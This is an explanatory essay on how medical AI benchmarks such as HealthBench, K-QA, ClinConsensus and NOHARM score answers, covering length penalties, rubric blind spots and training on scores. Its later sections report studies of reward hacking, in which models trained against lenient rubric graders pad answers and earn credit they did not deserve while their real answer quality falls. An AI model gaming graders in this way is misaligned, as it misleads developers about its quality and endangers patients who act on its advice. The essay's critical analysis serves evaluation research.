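OpenAI ran several of its models at different verbosity settings to decide how many points HealthBench Professional should subtract for long answers. A model has the same medical knowledge at every setting, so the change in its score between settings gives an estimate of how many points extra length adds. The rate was 1.47 points per 500 characters.

Let s be an answer's ordinary rubric score, as a fraction, and L its length in characters. The adjusted score is

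s_adj = s − c × (L − 2,000)

where c is the rate per character. Since 1.47 points is 0.0147 as a fraction, c = 0.0147 / 500 = 0.0000294. An answer of exactly 2,000 characters keeps its original score. That is about 330 words, or nearly four times the length of a typical physician's answer in K-QA.

An answer of 4,400 characters that earns 60% of the available points is 2,400 characters over the limit. The penalty is 2,400 × 0.0000294, or about 7 percentage points, which lowers the score to about 53%.

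OpenAI uses the same formula with different rates for the three versions of HealthBench. The last three columns show each rate applied to answers of different lengths.

| Benchmark | Points per 500 characters | Answer of 4,400 characters | Answer of 1,000 characters | Blank answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench Professional | 1.47 | −7.1 | +2.9 | +5.9 |
| HealthBench | 2.99 | −14.4 | +6.0 | +12.0 |
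| HealthBench Hard | 3.92 | −18.8 | +7.8 | +15.7 |
| HealthBench Consensus | 0.20 | −1.0 | +0.4 | +0.8 |

The rate for Hard is more than two and a half times the rate for Professional, so the 4,400-character answer would lose almost 19 points on Hard. The rate is probably higher partly because HealthBench's rubrics are longer than Professional's, so extra text can meet more criteria. Models also miss most of the points on Hard, which leaves many that a longer answer could earn. On Consensus, they already score about 95%, and writing more gains them almost nothing.

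Answers under 2,000 characters gain points, as the table shows. A program that returned only blank answers would therefore score 15.7 on Hard, if the blanks met no negative criteria. By comparison, GPT-5.3 Instant, a ChatGPT model, scored 20.2. OpenAI presumably did not design the formula for blank answers, but this result means that an adjusted score of 15 on Hard is no evidence of medical ability.

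*InclusionMed* uses the adjusted score for HealthBench Professional in its index. It corrects each answer's score for length before averaging and, as in HealthBench, limits only the final average. Because the correction is linear in answer length, the total deduction depends only on a model's average length. A model can therefore write 5,000 characters for a complicated case without increasing its total deduction if it shortens its answers to simple questions by the same amount.

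### How the adjustment changes published results

OpenAI reports scores with and without the adjustment for four ChatGPT models. These are the results on the full HealthBench.

| Model | Average length in characters | Unadjusted score | Adjusted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol (August) | 1,514 | 52.1 | 55.0 |
| GPT-5.5 Instant | 1,922 | 50.9 | 51.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna (August) | 1,567 | 50.7 | 53.3 |
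| GPT-5.3 Instant | 1,724 | 47.9 | 49.6 |

The length adjustment reverses the order of two models. GPT-5.6 Luna scores 0.2 points below GPT-5.5 Instant before the adjustment and 1.9 points above it afterwards. OpenAI's statement that Luna improved on GPT-5.5 Instant in every evaluation is true only of the adjusted scores. The exact rate of adjustment matters little, because Luna's answers were 355 characters shorter and any rate above roughly 0.3 points per 500 characters would put it ahead.

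The adjustment also triples GPT-5.6 Sol's lead over GPT-5.5 Instant, from 1.2 points to 3.6. Two thirds of the reported improvement therefore comes from shorter answers rather than from meeting more of the physicians' criteria. The reported improvement is real if Sol would have scored even higher with answers as long as GPT-5.5 Instant's, as the formula assumes.

On HealthBench Professional, all four models averaged more than 2,000 characters and lost points to the length adjustment, but their order stayed the same. GPT-5.5 Instant's lead over GPT-5.3 Instant shrank from 6.9 points to 5.5 because its answers were 490 characters longer. Sol's lead over GPT-5.5 Instant fell only from 15.9 points to 15.6. The adjustment matters most when models' scores are close or their answers differ a lot in length.

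Adjusted scores are not comparable with the HealthBench scores that OpenAI published in 2025, before it introduced the correction. GPT-5 Thinking scored 67.2% without the adjustment, and Sol scored 55.0% with it. If GPT-5 Thinking's answers had averaged 4,000 characters, the adjustment would have cut its score to about 55%. But Sol's unadjusted score is well below 67.2%, so some of the gap must have other causes, such as how long each model was allowed to reason.

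### Is one rate for every question fair?

A 4,000-character discharge summary loses 5.9 points on HealthBench Professional even if a clinician needs every line, while a one-line reply about a dose gains more than five. This has little effect on rankings, because every competent model has to write a long summary and loses about the same amount. But it distorts comparisons between kinds of task. A model could appear worse at writing documents than at answering short questions only because documents are longer.

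The adjustment also penalizes necessary detail only slightly, provided that the rubric includes that detail. At HealthBench Professional's rate, a 100-character warning about numbness lowers the score by about 0.3 points. If a task has four positive criteria of equal weight, meeting one more of them adds 25 points. Adding 500 characters therefore raises the expected score whenever it has more than about a 6% chance of meeting another criterion.

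Useful advice that no physician put in the rubric loses points and earns none. Each task has only about four criteria, so a good answer may contain a lot of such advice. Because the break-even chance is low, a model can also still raise its score by padding if it is fairly good at guessing what physicians look for.

The length correction penalizes useful text as much as filler. When OpenAI's models write more, some of the points they gain are for information the reader needs, and the formula subtracts those points too. OpenAI acknowledges that longer answers may be better when they add valuable information. A model whose extra text is more useful than what OpenAI's models add still gains points overall, but the penalty rate comes only from OpenAI's models and may not suit others.

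A straight line is probably also a poor fit for very short and very long answers. The first few hundred characters of an answer usually contain the main advice, and later paragraphs add less and less. If so, the formula subtracts too many points from very long answers and adds too few to very short ones.

Even so, leaving scores uncorrected seems worse for comparing similar models. At OpenAI's rate, a developer could gain about three points on HealthBench for every 500 characters added by changing a verbosity setting, without improving the model's medical knowledge. This gain is more than twice Sol's unadjusted lead over GPT-5.5 Instant. Without a correction, the ranking of models a few points apart could largely reflect how much they write.

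OpenAI publishes the adjusted score, the unadjusted score and the average length together. This answers much of the objection, because readers who find the rate too high can apply their own. At half the rate, for example, Sol's lead over GPT-5.5 Instant on HealthBench would be 2.4 points instead of 3.6.

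## Errors that the scores miss: one answer scored four ways

A patient asks whether she can take buspirone, an anxiety drug, together with sertraline, an antidepressant. The question comes from K-QA, which uses the brand names Buspar and Zoloft, but the reference statements, rubric and answers below are invented. The example assumes that graders make no mistakes, so every fault in the scores comes from the scoring methods.

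The reference has three must-have statements, and the rubric has four criteria.

| Must-have statement | Criterion | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Taking the two drugs together can cause serotonin syndrome | Warns about serotonin syndrome | +10 |
| Fever, agitation or shaking needs urgent care | Tells the patient to get urgent care for these symptoms | +8 |
| Patients should check with the prescriber before combining the drugs | Tells the patient to check with the prescriber | +5 |
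| (none) | Denies that the combination can cause serotonin syndrome | −8 |

Two versions of an answer each make 12 claims, and 11 of them are true. Version A includes all the advice in the table but wrongly adds that large amounts of grapefruit juice are harmless with buspirone. Version B is right about grapefruit juice but denies that the two drugs can cause serotonin syndrome. It still tells the patient to check with her prescriber and to get urgent care if she becomes feverish or shaky.

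Both errors matter. RedPharm Drug's US label, *Buspirone Hydrochloride Tablets, USP* (2024), describes a study in which healthy volunteers took buspirone with double-strength grapefruit juice, 200 ml three times a day. Their peak level of the drug was 4.3 times as high as without the juice, and their total exposure 9.2 times as high. The label tells patients to avoid such amounts. With the antibiotic erythromycin, exposure rose less, about sixfold, but the rise came with more side effects.

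Version B's error is worse. The label warns that serotonin syndrome, which can be life-threatening, may occur with buspirone and with sertraline's class of antidepressants, particularly when they are taken with other drugs that act on serotonin. It doesn't forbid taking buspirone with sertraline, so a good answer should warn about the combination without ruling it out.

| Method | Version A: wrong about grapefruit juice | Version B: wrong about serotonin syndrome |
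|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | 3 of 3 (100%) | 2 of 3 (67%) |
| Statements contradicted | 0 | 1 |
| Factual precision | 11 of 12 (92%) | 11 of 12 (92%) |
| Rubric score | 23 of 23 (100%) | 8 + 5 − 8 = 5 of 23 (22%) |
| Axis ratings if the physician notices the error | Incorrect content, incorrect recall, some possible harm | The same, plus conflict with consensus, an important omission and possible severe harm or death |
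| Axis ratings if the physician misses the error | No fault | No fault |

K-QA's measures and the rubric both give version A a perfect result. Claim checking finds the error in version A but gives the same score to version B, which is more dangerous. A physician using the Med-PaLM axes could distinguish the two if she knows about grapefruit juice and reads carefully enough to catch one wrong sentence among twelve claims.

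### An unlisted error costs nothing

Version A gets full marks for comprehensiveness and on the rubric because no statement or criterion mentions grapefruit juice. A more serious error could get the same scores. Suppose version A had instead told the patient that she could safely add an MAO inhibitor, an older type of antidepressant that, according to the label, must not be taken with buspirone. It would still score 100% for comprehensiveness and on the rubric, and 11 out of 12 for factual precision.

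A more careful physician could add a criterion about grapefruit juice, but a short list of criteria can't cover every possible mistake, even though it can usually cover the useful advice on a question. The label discusses buspirone's use with more than a dozen other drugs, and an answer could be wrong about any of them. It could also get a dose wrong or invent a study.

In *When Rubrics Fail*, Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026) tested how often this happens on real benchmarks. They had o3 answer questions from HealthBench, HealthBench Professional and LiveMedBench. Another model then inserted one error into each answer and left the rest unchanged. The errors came from a list of 13 types, including wrong doses, missed contraindications and fabricated evidence. The model that inserted them did not see the rubric, so it could not target or avoid particular criteria. The same grader then scored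 both versions.

The rubrics often gave the original and the altered answer the same score. In one example, introducing a hundredfold overdose did not change the score. The rubrics detected errors best when a criterion checked the fact that had changed, and were worse at detecting additional or unexpected errors.

Some of the unchanged scores may be reasonable, because not every inserted error was important. Twelve reviewers, including doctors, medical students and a pharmacist, checked 117 pairs of HealthBench answers, with two reviewers for each pair. But in 80.3% of their reviews, they judged that the error would change the diagnosis or the patient's care. The two reviewers agreed on 69.2% of the pairs.

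A separate experiment by Farrow and colleagues shows how much rubrics depend on criteria that name specific facts. The researchers used 490 pairs of correct and false answers to medical questions and measured how often a rubric scored the correct answer higher, counting ties as half. For the false answers that were hardest to detect, a set of very specific rubrics reached 0.792, where 0.5 would mean they could not tell the answers apart. When the researchers removed the criteria that checked facts, the figure fell to 0.662 and the share of ties rose from 3.6% to 39%. Excluding ties, the correct answer scored higher in about 77% of all pairs with those criteria and 47% without them.

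The specific rubrics had an unusual advantage because the model that wrote them had access to background information about the correct answer. They still scored the false answer higher in about 19% of the hardest pairs.

HealthBench Professional's rubrics are too short to include many such checks. In *Are We Grading Properly?*, Dixit and Hosseini (2026) count 1,135 criteria for the benchmark's 525 tasks, or just over two per task. They used five language models to judge whether each rubric left out a requirement that the prompt implied, and by majority vote, 89.1% of the rubrics did.

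That percentage is a rough guide at best, because the five models agreed poorly about which rubrics and criteria had faults, with average kappas between 0.08 and 0.30 depending on the type of fault. A model asked to look for a missing requirement can nearly always name one, and a physician may have left it out on purpose. But with two criteria per task, most sentences in a long answer can't affect the score.

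### Equal counts, unequal harm

Claim checking gives versions A and B the same score because it weighs all errors equally. K-QA also weighs its must-have statements equally. Version B loses a third of its comprehensiveness for denying a life-threatening risk, but an answer that warned about serotonin syndrome and omitted the prescriber would lose the same amount. In an appendix, Manes and colleagues give a more general formula in which each statement can have its own weight. If the statement about serotonin syndrome had a weight of three and the others a weight of one, version B's comprehensiveness would fall from 67% to 40%. Version A's would stay at 100% because no statement covers its error.

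Comprehensiveness also gives the same score to an answer that denies a risk and one that omits it. An answer that never mentioned serotonin syndrome would score 67%, like version B. But a patient who reads that there is no risk probably won't ask her pharmacist about it, though she might have if the answer hadn't mentioned it. K-QA's count of contradictions and the rubric's −8 criterion both separate the two answers. Without that criterion, both would score 13 out of 23, or 57%, on the rubric.

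Even with that criterion, version B's score is positive, because its good advice adds 13 points and the dangerous sentence subtracts only 8. The good advice doesn't offset the risk to a patient in the same way. Advice to consult the prescriber may protect her if she follows it, but she has less reason to do so after reading that the drugs are safe together. GAPS sets an answer's score to zero for any critical error. That rule would prevent the offsetting in version B, but it would not apply to a critical error that the rubric left out.

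In some rubrics, a single criterion can give full points to an incomplete answer. HealthBench Professional has many criteria that award full points for "at least one of the following". If the +8 criterion in the example had this form, an answer that mentioned fever but not agitation or shaking would earn all 8 points. Dixit and Hosseini examined 219 such criteria and found that the answer met exactly one of the listed items in 52 of them.

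They then split these criteria into separate items, divided the points equally and had the same grader score the same answers again. Scores on the affected conversations fell by 8 to 16 points, depending on the models used. Splitting criteria that demanded "all of the following" raised scores, because answers could now earn partial credit. With both kinds split, scores for six models fell by up to 2.9 points across the benchmark, but their ranking did not change. Splitting is not always right, because sometimes "either one" is the correct advice, as it was for K-QA's question about blood pressure drugs. Dixit and Hosseini leave it to clinicians to decide which criteria to split.

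### What an average hides

A benchmark's headline score averages over many answers, so rare failures barely change it. Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions like this one, 990 of them flawlessly and ten as badly as version B. Ten of the thousand patients would read that a dangerous combination is safe, but the average rubric score would fall only 0.8 points, to 99.2%. HealthBench's length adjustment deducts about as much for 130 extra characters per answer. If the ten bad answers were like version A, the average would be 100%.

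A developer could report the share of answers with a dangerous error next to the average. This would make the ten answers visible, but estimating the rate of a rare error takes a large test. If none of HealthBench Professional's 525 tasks produced a dangerous answer, the true rate for similar tasks could still be as high as about one in 175, at the 95% confidence level. For a chatbot that answers a million health questions a day, that would mean almost 6,000 dangerous answers a day.

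### ClinConsensus: no credit below ten criteria

Zheng and colleagues designed ClinConsensus's main score to stop answers from collecting credit for scattered good points. If an answer meets s of a case's 30 criteria, its score is

score = max(0, s − 9) / 21

An answer that meets nine or fewer criteria scores zero, and each criterion beyond nine adds 1/21, or 4.8 points. The benchmark's overall score is the average over all cases.

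| Criteria met, of 30 | Plain percentage | Score with the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 30.0% | 0% |
| 10 | 33.3% | 4.8% |
| 15 | 50.0% | 28.6% |
| 29 | 96.7% | 95.2% |
| 30 | 100% | 100% |

The threshold comes from physicians' performance. Physicians wrote answers to 285 of the cases, and a separate group graded the answers. They met an average of 10.19 criteria, which Zheng and colleagues rounded to ten. The median was nine, so at least half of the answers would have received no credit. Zheng and colleagues therefore describe the threshold as a reference point for coverage, not a standard of safety.

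The problem they wanted to address is real. On average, answers from the eleven models they tested met 60.2% of a set of general criteria on matters such as communication and disclaimers, but only 38.8% of the criteria about the medical content of the case. Of the 27,500 answers, 2,608 (9.5%) met eight or nine criteria and so got no credit. One case involved a cancer patient on immunotherapy with suspected lung inflammation, a side effect of the treatment. The models met an average of 27.6% of the criteria for this case, and all of them left out the same specialist tests and steps for managing the side effect.

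Zheng and colleagues emphasize the gap between the two ways of scoring. The models met between 39.6% and 52.1% of the criteria, but their scores with the threshold were 17.8% to 32.9%, or 19 to 22 points lower. Most of this gap comes from the formula. A model that met exactly 15 criteria in every case would never fall below the threshold, yet its score would drop from 50% to 28.6%, a gap of 21 points. The gap is therefore poor evidence of how often answers fell short, and the count of near misses is better evidence.

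The eleven models also rank in the same order with the threshold as they do by the plain percentage of criteria met. This makes sense if models that do well on average also do well on most individual cases, but it means a buyer choosing between these models would learn nothing new from the threshold.

Dangerous answers can still pass because the threshold depends on how many criteria an answer meets, not which ones. An answer that meets 29 criteria and fails the one about a fatal drug interaction scores 95.2%. An answer that meets all 30 and adds an error that no criterion covers scores 100%. In the buspirone example, version B would pass under a rule that required two of the three must-have statements.

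Drug interactions are also one of the models' weaker areas. With the threshold, the models averaged 17.8% on cases about drug interactions and contraindications, compared with 36.5% on extracting information from clinical documents. GPT-5.2, the best model overall, scored 26.0% and 42.0% on these two kinds of case. Because errors about interactions can be serious, a developer might reasonably require an answer to meet certain criteria before it gets any credit. Physicians would then have to mark which criteria are essential, as K-QA's physicians did, instead of the benchmark using a single count for every case.

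### NOHARM: rating each action by its potential harm

*First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) starts from the harm that could follow if a doctor acted on an answer as written. Its benchmark uses 100 cases, ten from each of ten specialties, based on written consultations at Stanford in which a primary care doctor asks a specialist for advice. Each case also has ten variants with changed details that should not affect the advice, for a total of 1,100 tasks.

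To get a wide range of actions, the researchers asked eight language models for good and bad recommendations on each case. They merged the 17,278 suggestions into 4,249 distinct actions, or about 42 per case. Three physicians, at least two of them specialists, then rated each action from 1 to 9.

| Rating | Meaning | Harm if the answer gets it wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | Should be recommended | Severe if left out |
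| 8 | Should be recommended | Moderate if left out |
| 7 | Should be recommended | Mild if left out |
| 4–6 | Uncertain | None counted |
| 3 | Should not be recommended | Mild if recommended |
| 2 | Should not be recommended | Moderate if recommended |
| 1 | Should not be recommended | Severe if recommended |

An error counts as severe only if all three physicians rated it severe. A grader made up of two Gemini models extracts the actions from an answer and matches them to the list. On 1,410 labels, its average kappa with physicians was 0.804, compared with 0.784 between physicians.

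In one case, a woman with advanced melanoma had a serious reaction to an infusion of the cancer drug nivolumab, and her doctor asks whether she can continue. GPT-5.5's answer was to hold the next dose and refer her urgently to an allergist, and the grader found no errors in it. Gemini 2.5 Pro's answer was to go ahead with a slower infusion and preventive drugs. Many sentences in Gemini's answer are sensible, including its advice on monitoring, but they depend on giving her the drug again.

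The share of cases with a potentially severe error ranged from 2.9% to 24.6% across 20 recent language models and four clinical tools that search medical sources. The clinical tools had the lowest rates. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions, such as failing to recommend a critical test, and the rest were wrong actions.

The researchers also scored an imaginary answer that recommends nothing. It had potential for severe harm in 37% of cases, so only those cases contain an action that all three physicians considered dangerous to leave out. If four fifths of the worst model's severe cases came from omissions, that model left out such an action in roughly half of those cases.

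Claim checking is the only automated method that catches version A's error, but it does not penalize omissions, the most common kind of severe error in NOHARM.

*IatroBench* (2026), which also scores omissions and harmful advice separately, found a similar imbalance. Average harm from omissions ranged from 0.79 to 2.28 across six models, while harm from wrong advice was 0.61 or less for all of them. Mistral Large and Claude Opus had similar scores for omissions (0.86 and 0.79), but Mistral Large's score for wrong advice was almost four times as high (0.61 against 0.16). A single total would make this difference harder to see. Opus also graded the answers, so its own low scores deserve some caution.

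NOHARM's high share of omissions may partly reflect how it counts errors. A model can be marked down for omitting any recommended action on the list, but a wrong action counts only if it matches something on the list. If a new model recommends something dangerous that none of the eight earlier models suggested and that matches no listed action, its score doesn't drop. This is less likely with a list of 42 actions than with a rubric of two criteria, but an answer like version A could still go unpenalized.

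The grader also often marks advice as omitted when an answer only implies it. Many omissions concern counselling and follow-up, which a doctor might take for granted. Prompting the general-purpose models for complete recommendations improved their results, so some omissions came from how the models interpreted the task rather than from missing medical knowledge.

Wu and colleagues do weight errors by severity, giving mild, moderate and severe errors weights of 1, 8 and 24 in their overall score. They chose these weights because small changes to them left the ranking of models stable, not because they judged one severe error to be as bad as 24 mild ones. The share of cases with a severe error doesn't depend on these weights, and good advice can't offset a severe error in that measure.

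Variants of a case tend to produce the same result, so the 1,100 tasks also provide less evidence about rare errors than their number suggests. Based on the correlation Wu and colleagues report, the tasks are equivalent to roughly 115 to 185 independent cases. The researchers caution that their rates describe this set of cases, not how often patients would be harmed.

### General penalties and separate harm reviews

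A benchmark could add the same negative criterion to every rubric, such as "makes any claim that could seriously harm the patient", so that no physician would have to foresee the grapefruit error. If the penalty were 8 points, version A would fall from 23 points to 15, a score of 65%. Version B would lose 8 points twice for the same sentence and end at −3, unless the rubric ruled out double penalties.

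ClinConsensus has something close to this in its bank of 73 general criteria, which includes items on whether an answer avoids invented medical content and whether the likelihood and severity of possible harm are low. Physicians used the bank as a guide when they wrote the criteria for each case, so these items do not automatically apply to every case.

Under a general criterion such as "any harmful claim", the grader has to find the harmful sentence and recognize the danger unaided, so a grader that shares the tested model's misconception would pass the answer. A criterion that names grapefruit juice specifies what to look for. In Farrow and colleagues' experiment with paired answers, results under a generic rubric depended heavily on which model did the grading, and the differences narrowed as the rubrics became more specific.

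Farrow and colleagues also tried two ways of catching errors that the rubrics had missed. Criteria aimed at known types of error caught some of them, as did checking the answers against retrieved sources. Both methods also flagged some of the original answers. Some of these flags were probably false alarms, but others may have pointed to real errors, since o3 wrote the original answers and nobody had certified them as correct.

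A separate harm review would keep the rubric for measuring useful advice and have someone else read the whole answer for danger. The result would not be added to the rubric score, so useful advice could not offset danger. The reviewer could also catch missing warnings and errors that the rubric does not list. Physicians are the obvious reviewers, but using them would bring back the expense that rubrics were meant to avoid.

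*No-Harm-Jury* (2026) proposes a panel of language models as a cheaper substitute for physician ratings. The panel judges each answer on several kinds of harm, including psychological and economic harm, which NOHARM's physicians did not rate. A panel is less likely than a single model to miss a harm, but its models have learned from much of the same text. If public sources rarely mention a drug interaction, as Manes and colleagues suspected of the one between buspirone and sertraline, the whole panel may miss it.

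False alarms are the other difficulty. *No-Harm-Jury* cites a study by Draelos and colleagues in which 5% to 13% of four models' answers to 222 patient questions were unsafe. Suppose 50 of 1,000 answers are unsafe, and a panel catches 80% of them but also flags 10% of the safe ones. It would flag 40 unsafe answers and 95 safe ones. Counting all 135 as harmful would give a rate of 13.5%, when the true rate is 5%.

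The panel would be more useful as a filter. Physicians could read the 135 flagged answers instead of all 1,000, confirm the real errors and grade their severity. They would also need to read a random sample of the other 865, because ten unsafe answers would still be among them.

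## What happens when models are trained on the scores

Developers can also use a benchmark score to guide training if a computer can calculate it in seconds. They sample several answers from a model, score them, and adjust the model to make answers like the best-scoring ones more likely. The model gets better at earning points, whether the points reflect good medical advice or the grader's mistakes.

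### OLAPH: training a model on its own best answers

Jeong and colleagues used MedLFQA this way in 2024. Their method, OLAPH, works in rounds:

1. The model writes six answers to each question. For one it always picks the most probable next word, and for the other five it picks words with some randomness.
2. A program scores each answer against the reference.
3. Answers that score above 200 go into a preferred set, and the others go into a rejected set.
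4. Training makes the preferred answers more likely and the rejected ones less likely.
5. The updated model writes new answers, and the process repeats.

The score in step 2 is a sum of three parts:

score = word overlap + similarity in meaning + (comprehensiveness − hallucination rate)

Word overlap is the sum of three ROUGE scores, which count words and phrases shared with the reference, and can reach 300. Similarity is the sum of scores from two small models that compare meaning, and can reach 200. The last part, which the paper calls factuality, runs from −100 to 100. An answer with 40 for overlap, 115 for similarity and 50 for factuality scores 205 and is preferred. If its factuality were 20, it would score 175 and be rejected.

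Step 4 uses direct preference optimization. For a preferred answer w and a rejected answer l to the same question, training maximizes

log σ(r(w) − r(l)), where r(y) = β × (log p(y) − log p₀(y))

Here p(y) is the model's probability of giving answer y, p₀(y) is that probability before this training, and σ is a function that turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The expression grows when the preferred answer gains probability relative to the rejected one. The constant β controls how close the model stays to its starting point.

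Jeong and colleagues tested models on K-QA's 201 physician-answered questions after training them on the rest of MedLFQA. None of the test questions were used in training, but about 900 of the training questions came from patients of the same clinic. The table shows the results for five models of about seven billion parameters after one round of training.

| Model | Comprehensiveness | Hallucination rate | Factuality (the difference) |
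|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 51.7 → 64.4 | 50.9 → 35.9 | 0.8 → 28.5 |
| Mistral | 58.2 → 74.1 | 42.4 → 23.7 | 15.8 → 50.4 |
| Meditron | 46.1 → 71.4 | 56.9 → 28.8 | −10.8 → 42.6 |
| Self-BioRAG | 68.2 → 72.2 | 34.9 → 29.9 | 33.3 → 42.3 |
| BioMistral | 38.6 → 78.4 | 64.6 → 27.3 | −26.0 → 51.1 |

Every model improved, and BioMistral almost caught up with GPT-3.5-Turbo, which scored 52.5. An appendix reports much higher scores. BioMistral reaches 81.2 after one round and 86.5 after two, and Self-BioRAG reaches 92.3 and 94.5, well above GPT-4o's 85.9. It is unclear why the two sets of results differ.

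The appendix also shows that the gains depended on the weights in the formula. When Jeong and colleagues gave factuality a weight of zero, two rounds of training raised BioMistral's word overlap from 22.3 to 51.2 but left its factuality at about 33. When they gave factuality full weight, it rose from 38.2 to 86.5.

### What the FActScore check can exclude

The same grader, BioBERT, scored the answers in training and in the final test, so a model could have scored higher by exploiting BioBERT's errors. Jeong and colleagues therefore also measured FActScore, which was not used in training. GPT-3.5 checked the answers' claims against Wikipedia and a medical library. FActScores fell after an initial fine-tuning step, then rose over the later rounds.

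This makes it unlikely that the whole gain came from BioBERT's mistakes or from copying the reference's wording, because FActScore used a different grader and different evidence. But FActScore measures only precision, so the models may have learned to write more true sentences that don't help the patient. Jeong and colleagues also used the version without a penalty for short answers.

In one of their examples with this problem, a patient who takes Zyrtec for allergies asks whether hydroxyzine is safe to take with it. After two rounds, Mistral's answer describes what hydroxyzine treats, misspells its name several ways and warns about a different class of drugs. It never says whether the patient can take the two together, yet its factuality score is 100. In another example, BioMistral's answer about Lexapro scores 88.9, although it says the drug raises the level of "shrill" (presumably serotonin)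 in the brain and omits the boxed warning about suicidal thoughts that K-QA's physician included.

### Turning criteria into a reward

Most of the newer work uses rubrics and reinforcement learning. The model writes a group of answers to one question, a grader marks each criterion as met or not met, and the share of points earned becomes the answer's reward. Training then makes answers above the group's average more likely and those below it less likely. Suppose the rubric for the muscle-pain question awards 5 points for the numbness warning and 3 for a suitable treatment, and the model writes four answers. The first includes both and earns 100%, the second includes only the warning and earns 62.5%, the third includes only the treatment and earns 37.5%, and the fourth includes neither and earns 0%. The average is 50%, so training makes the first two more likely and the last two less likely.

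HealthBench is an obvious source of such rubrics because its conversations and criteria are public. *Self-Rewarding Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning for Open-Ended Reasoning* (2025) trained Qwen3-32B, an open model, on easier HealthBench conversations, with the model grading its own answers. The trained model then scored higher than o3 on HealthBench Hard. The comparison is uneven, since Qwen3-32B had been trained on rubrics of the same kind and o3 came out before the benchmark.

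Other researchers avoid training on HealthBench's rubrics. Yang, Janghorbani and colleagues (2026), in *Health-SCORE*, replaced them with general criteria that apply to many questions. Their models performed about as well as models trained on rubrics that people wrote for each question, at a much lower cost. *Multidimensional Rubric-oriented Reward Model Learning via Geometric Projection Reference Constraints* (2025), which introduced the medical model Shanzhi-M1, kept all its training data separate from HealthBench.

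Rubric training can raise a model's HealthBench score without improving its results on other benchmarks. *ConRub-Med* (2026) reports that rubric training raised Qwen3-32B from 9.5 to 33.2 on HealthBench Hard but lowered it from 22.4 to 17.6 on MedXpertQA, a set of difficult exam questions. The model probably did not lose much medical knowledge, but there is no sign that it gained any.

### When the training grader is too lenient

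In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) tested how much of a score gain remains when the grader changes. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on about 12,500 medical questions, once with GPT-4o mini as the grader and once with the stronger gpt-oss-120b. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 then judged the same answers on the same criteria.

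With GPT-4o mini as the training grader, the training reward kept rising while the panel's scores levelled off. On criteria for which the model had just begun to earn credit, all three panel members rejected 39% of the new credits early in training and 65% by the end. With gpt-oss-120b, the share stayed between 15% and 21%. The training graders typically accepted an answer that met only part of a criterion, credited something the answer only implied, or accepted a related but different fact.

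The two models diverged in the same way on HealthBench, which was not used in training. The model trained with GPT-4o mini peaked at 29.3% and later lost a quarter of its gain, while the other reached 31.6% and was still improving when training ended. The training reward alone would not have shown a developer that the first model had peaked.

Training with a better grader, gpt-oss-120b, still made answers worse in some respects. When the panel of three models compared answers using the rubrics, it preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions, but it preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when it compared answers without them. On seven-point scales, training raised completeness by 1.1 points but lowered factual correctness by 0.9, relevance by 1.1 and conciseness by 2.9.

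### Higher scores, worse answers

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) found a similar reversal on criteria that physicians had written. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on medical rubrics from another dataset, then tested it on HealthBench. They scored its answers separately on the criteria specific to each conversation and on the consensus criteria, which they had kept out of training. The grader, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, was not the one used in training.

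| Reward used in training | Conversation-specific criteria | Consensus criteria |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Points added up, criterion by criterion | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| The same, with a lower length limit | 30.4 | 27.1 |
| Criteria in groups, with credit only if the whole group is met | 33.8 | 34.9 |
| One overall score for the whole list | 34.9 | 36.7 |
| ProRubric: rewritten groups, each with a condition that cancels its credit | 35.0 | 36.8 |

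Training with the ordinary reward raised the score on the first set of criteria by 5.5 points and cut the score on the second set by more than half. The gain remained when a different grader scored the answers, so a second grader alone would not have revealed the problem. Two models that compared answers without any rubric also chose the original model's answers more often, one in 66% of pairs and the other in 94%.

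The trained model answered the test message "My baby has a fever" with almost 11,000 characters and failed both consensus criteria for the conversation. One of them requires that a referral to care not be buried in long text. But length alone doesn't explain the result, because cutting answers by 42% barely changed the consensus score.

The researchers blame the scoring method, which adds up points. Before any training, they edited answers to 300 cases and measured how the reward changed. Naming one more relevant item, without discussing it, raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important recommendation lowered it by 0.9. A model could therefore drop the most important advice and still increase its reward by briefly mentioning something else relevant.

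Mahmoud and colleagues favour another explanation, that rubrics list what to include far more fully than what to avoid. In the rubrics they examined, 90.2% of the weight was for including something and 8.6% was for avoiding errors or unwanted content. HealthBench is less lopsided, at 76.1% and 22.5%.

Both explanations are probably partly right. Changing only how the same criteria were combined recovered 8.9 to 10.7 of the 28.1 points lost on the consensus criteria, so the way they are combined matters. But most of the loss remained, and the model ended well below its original score under every reward in the table. Even ProRubric's answers were about three times as long as the original model's, which suggests that the model still gained by adding material that no criterion penalized. A strong penalty for drifting from the original model brought the consensus score back up, but only because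 the model then learned very little.

Imitating good answers worked better in this experiment. Training the same model on the dataset's example answers, without any rubric reward, raised its score on the consensus criteria to 66.3 and also improved its overall HealthBench score. But its MedQA score fell by 5.7 points, more than under any of the rubric rewards.

Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues also trained on example answers, and they checked the result in more ways than most. Their 70-billion-parameter model gained 9.9 points on HealthBench, or 4.6 after adjusting for length. On clinicians' short cases, it had an 89.7% win rate over the original model, based on the combined judgments of three grader models. Its average on four exam benchmarks rose by 5.3 points. But its score for following precise instructions, such as a required format, fell by at least 17 points, as did the scores of three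 of their other five models.

Physicians did not read the trained models' answers in any of these comparisons. Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues had tested their graders against clinicians' preferences, though on other models' answers. In the two studies of rubric rewards, the main evidence that answers got worse is that several models from different companies rated them worse. That evidence is fairly strong for long, unfocused replies, but weaker for medical errors that all the graders might miss.

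### Tuning MDIA on 525 public tasks

A developer can also fit a system to a benchmark without training a model. Cruz and Rey-Blanco changed MDIA's prompts, tools and software over many versions and tested these versions on the same 525 HealthBench Professional tasks.

| Version | Main change | Score with GPT-5.4 as grader | Score with Gemini 2.5 Pro as grader |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0.27 | Check for dangerous prescriptions | 51.5 | 59.9 |
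| 1.0.36 | Wider check, specialist prompts | 52.2 | 61.0 |
| 1.0.38 | Template for requests with little detail | 49.5 | 58.5 |
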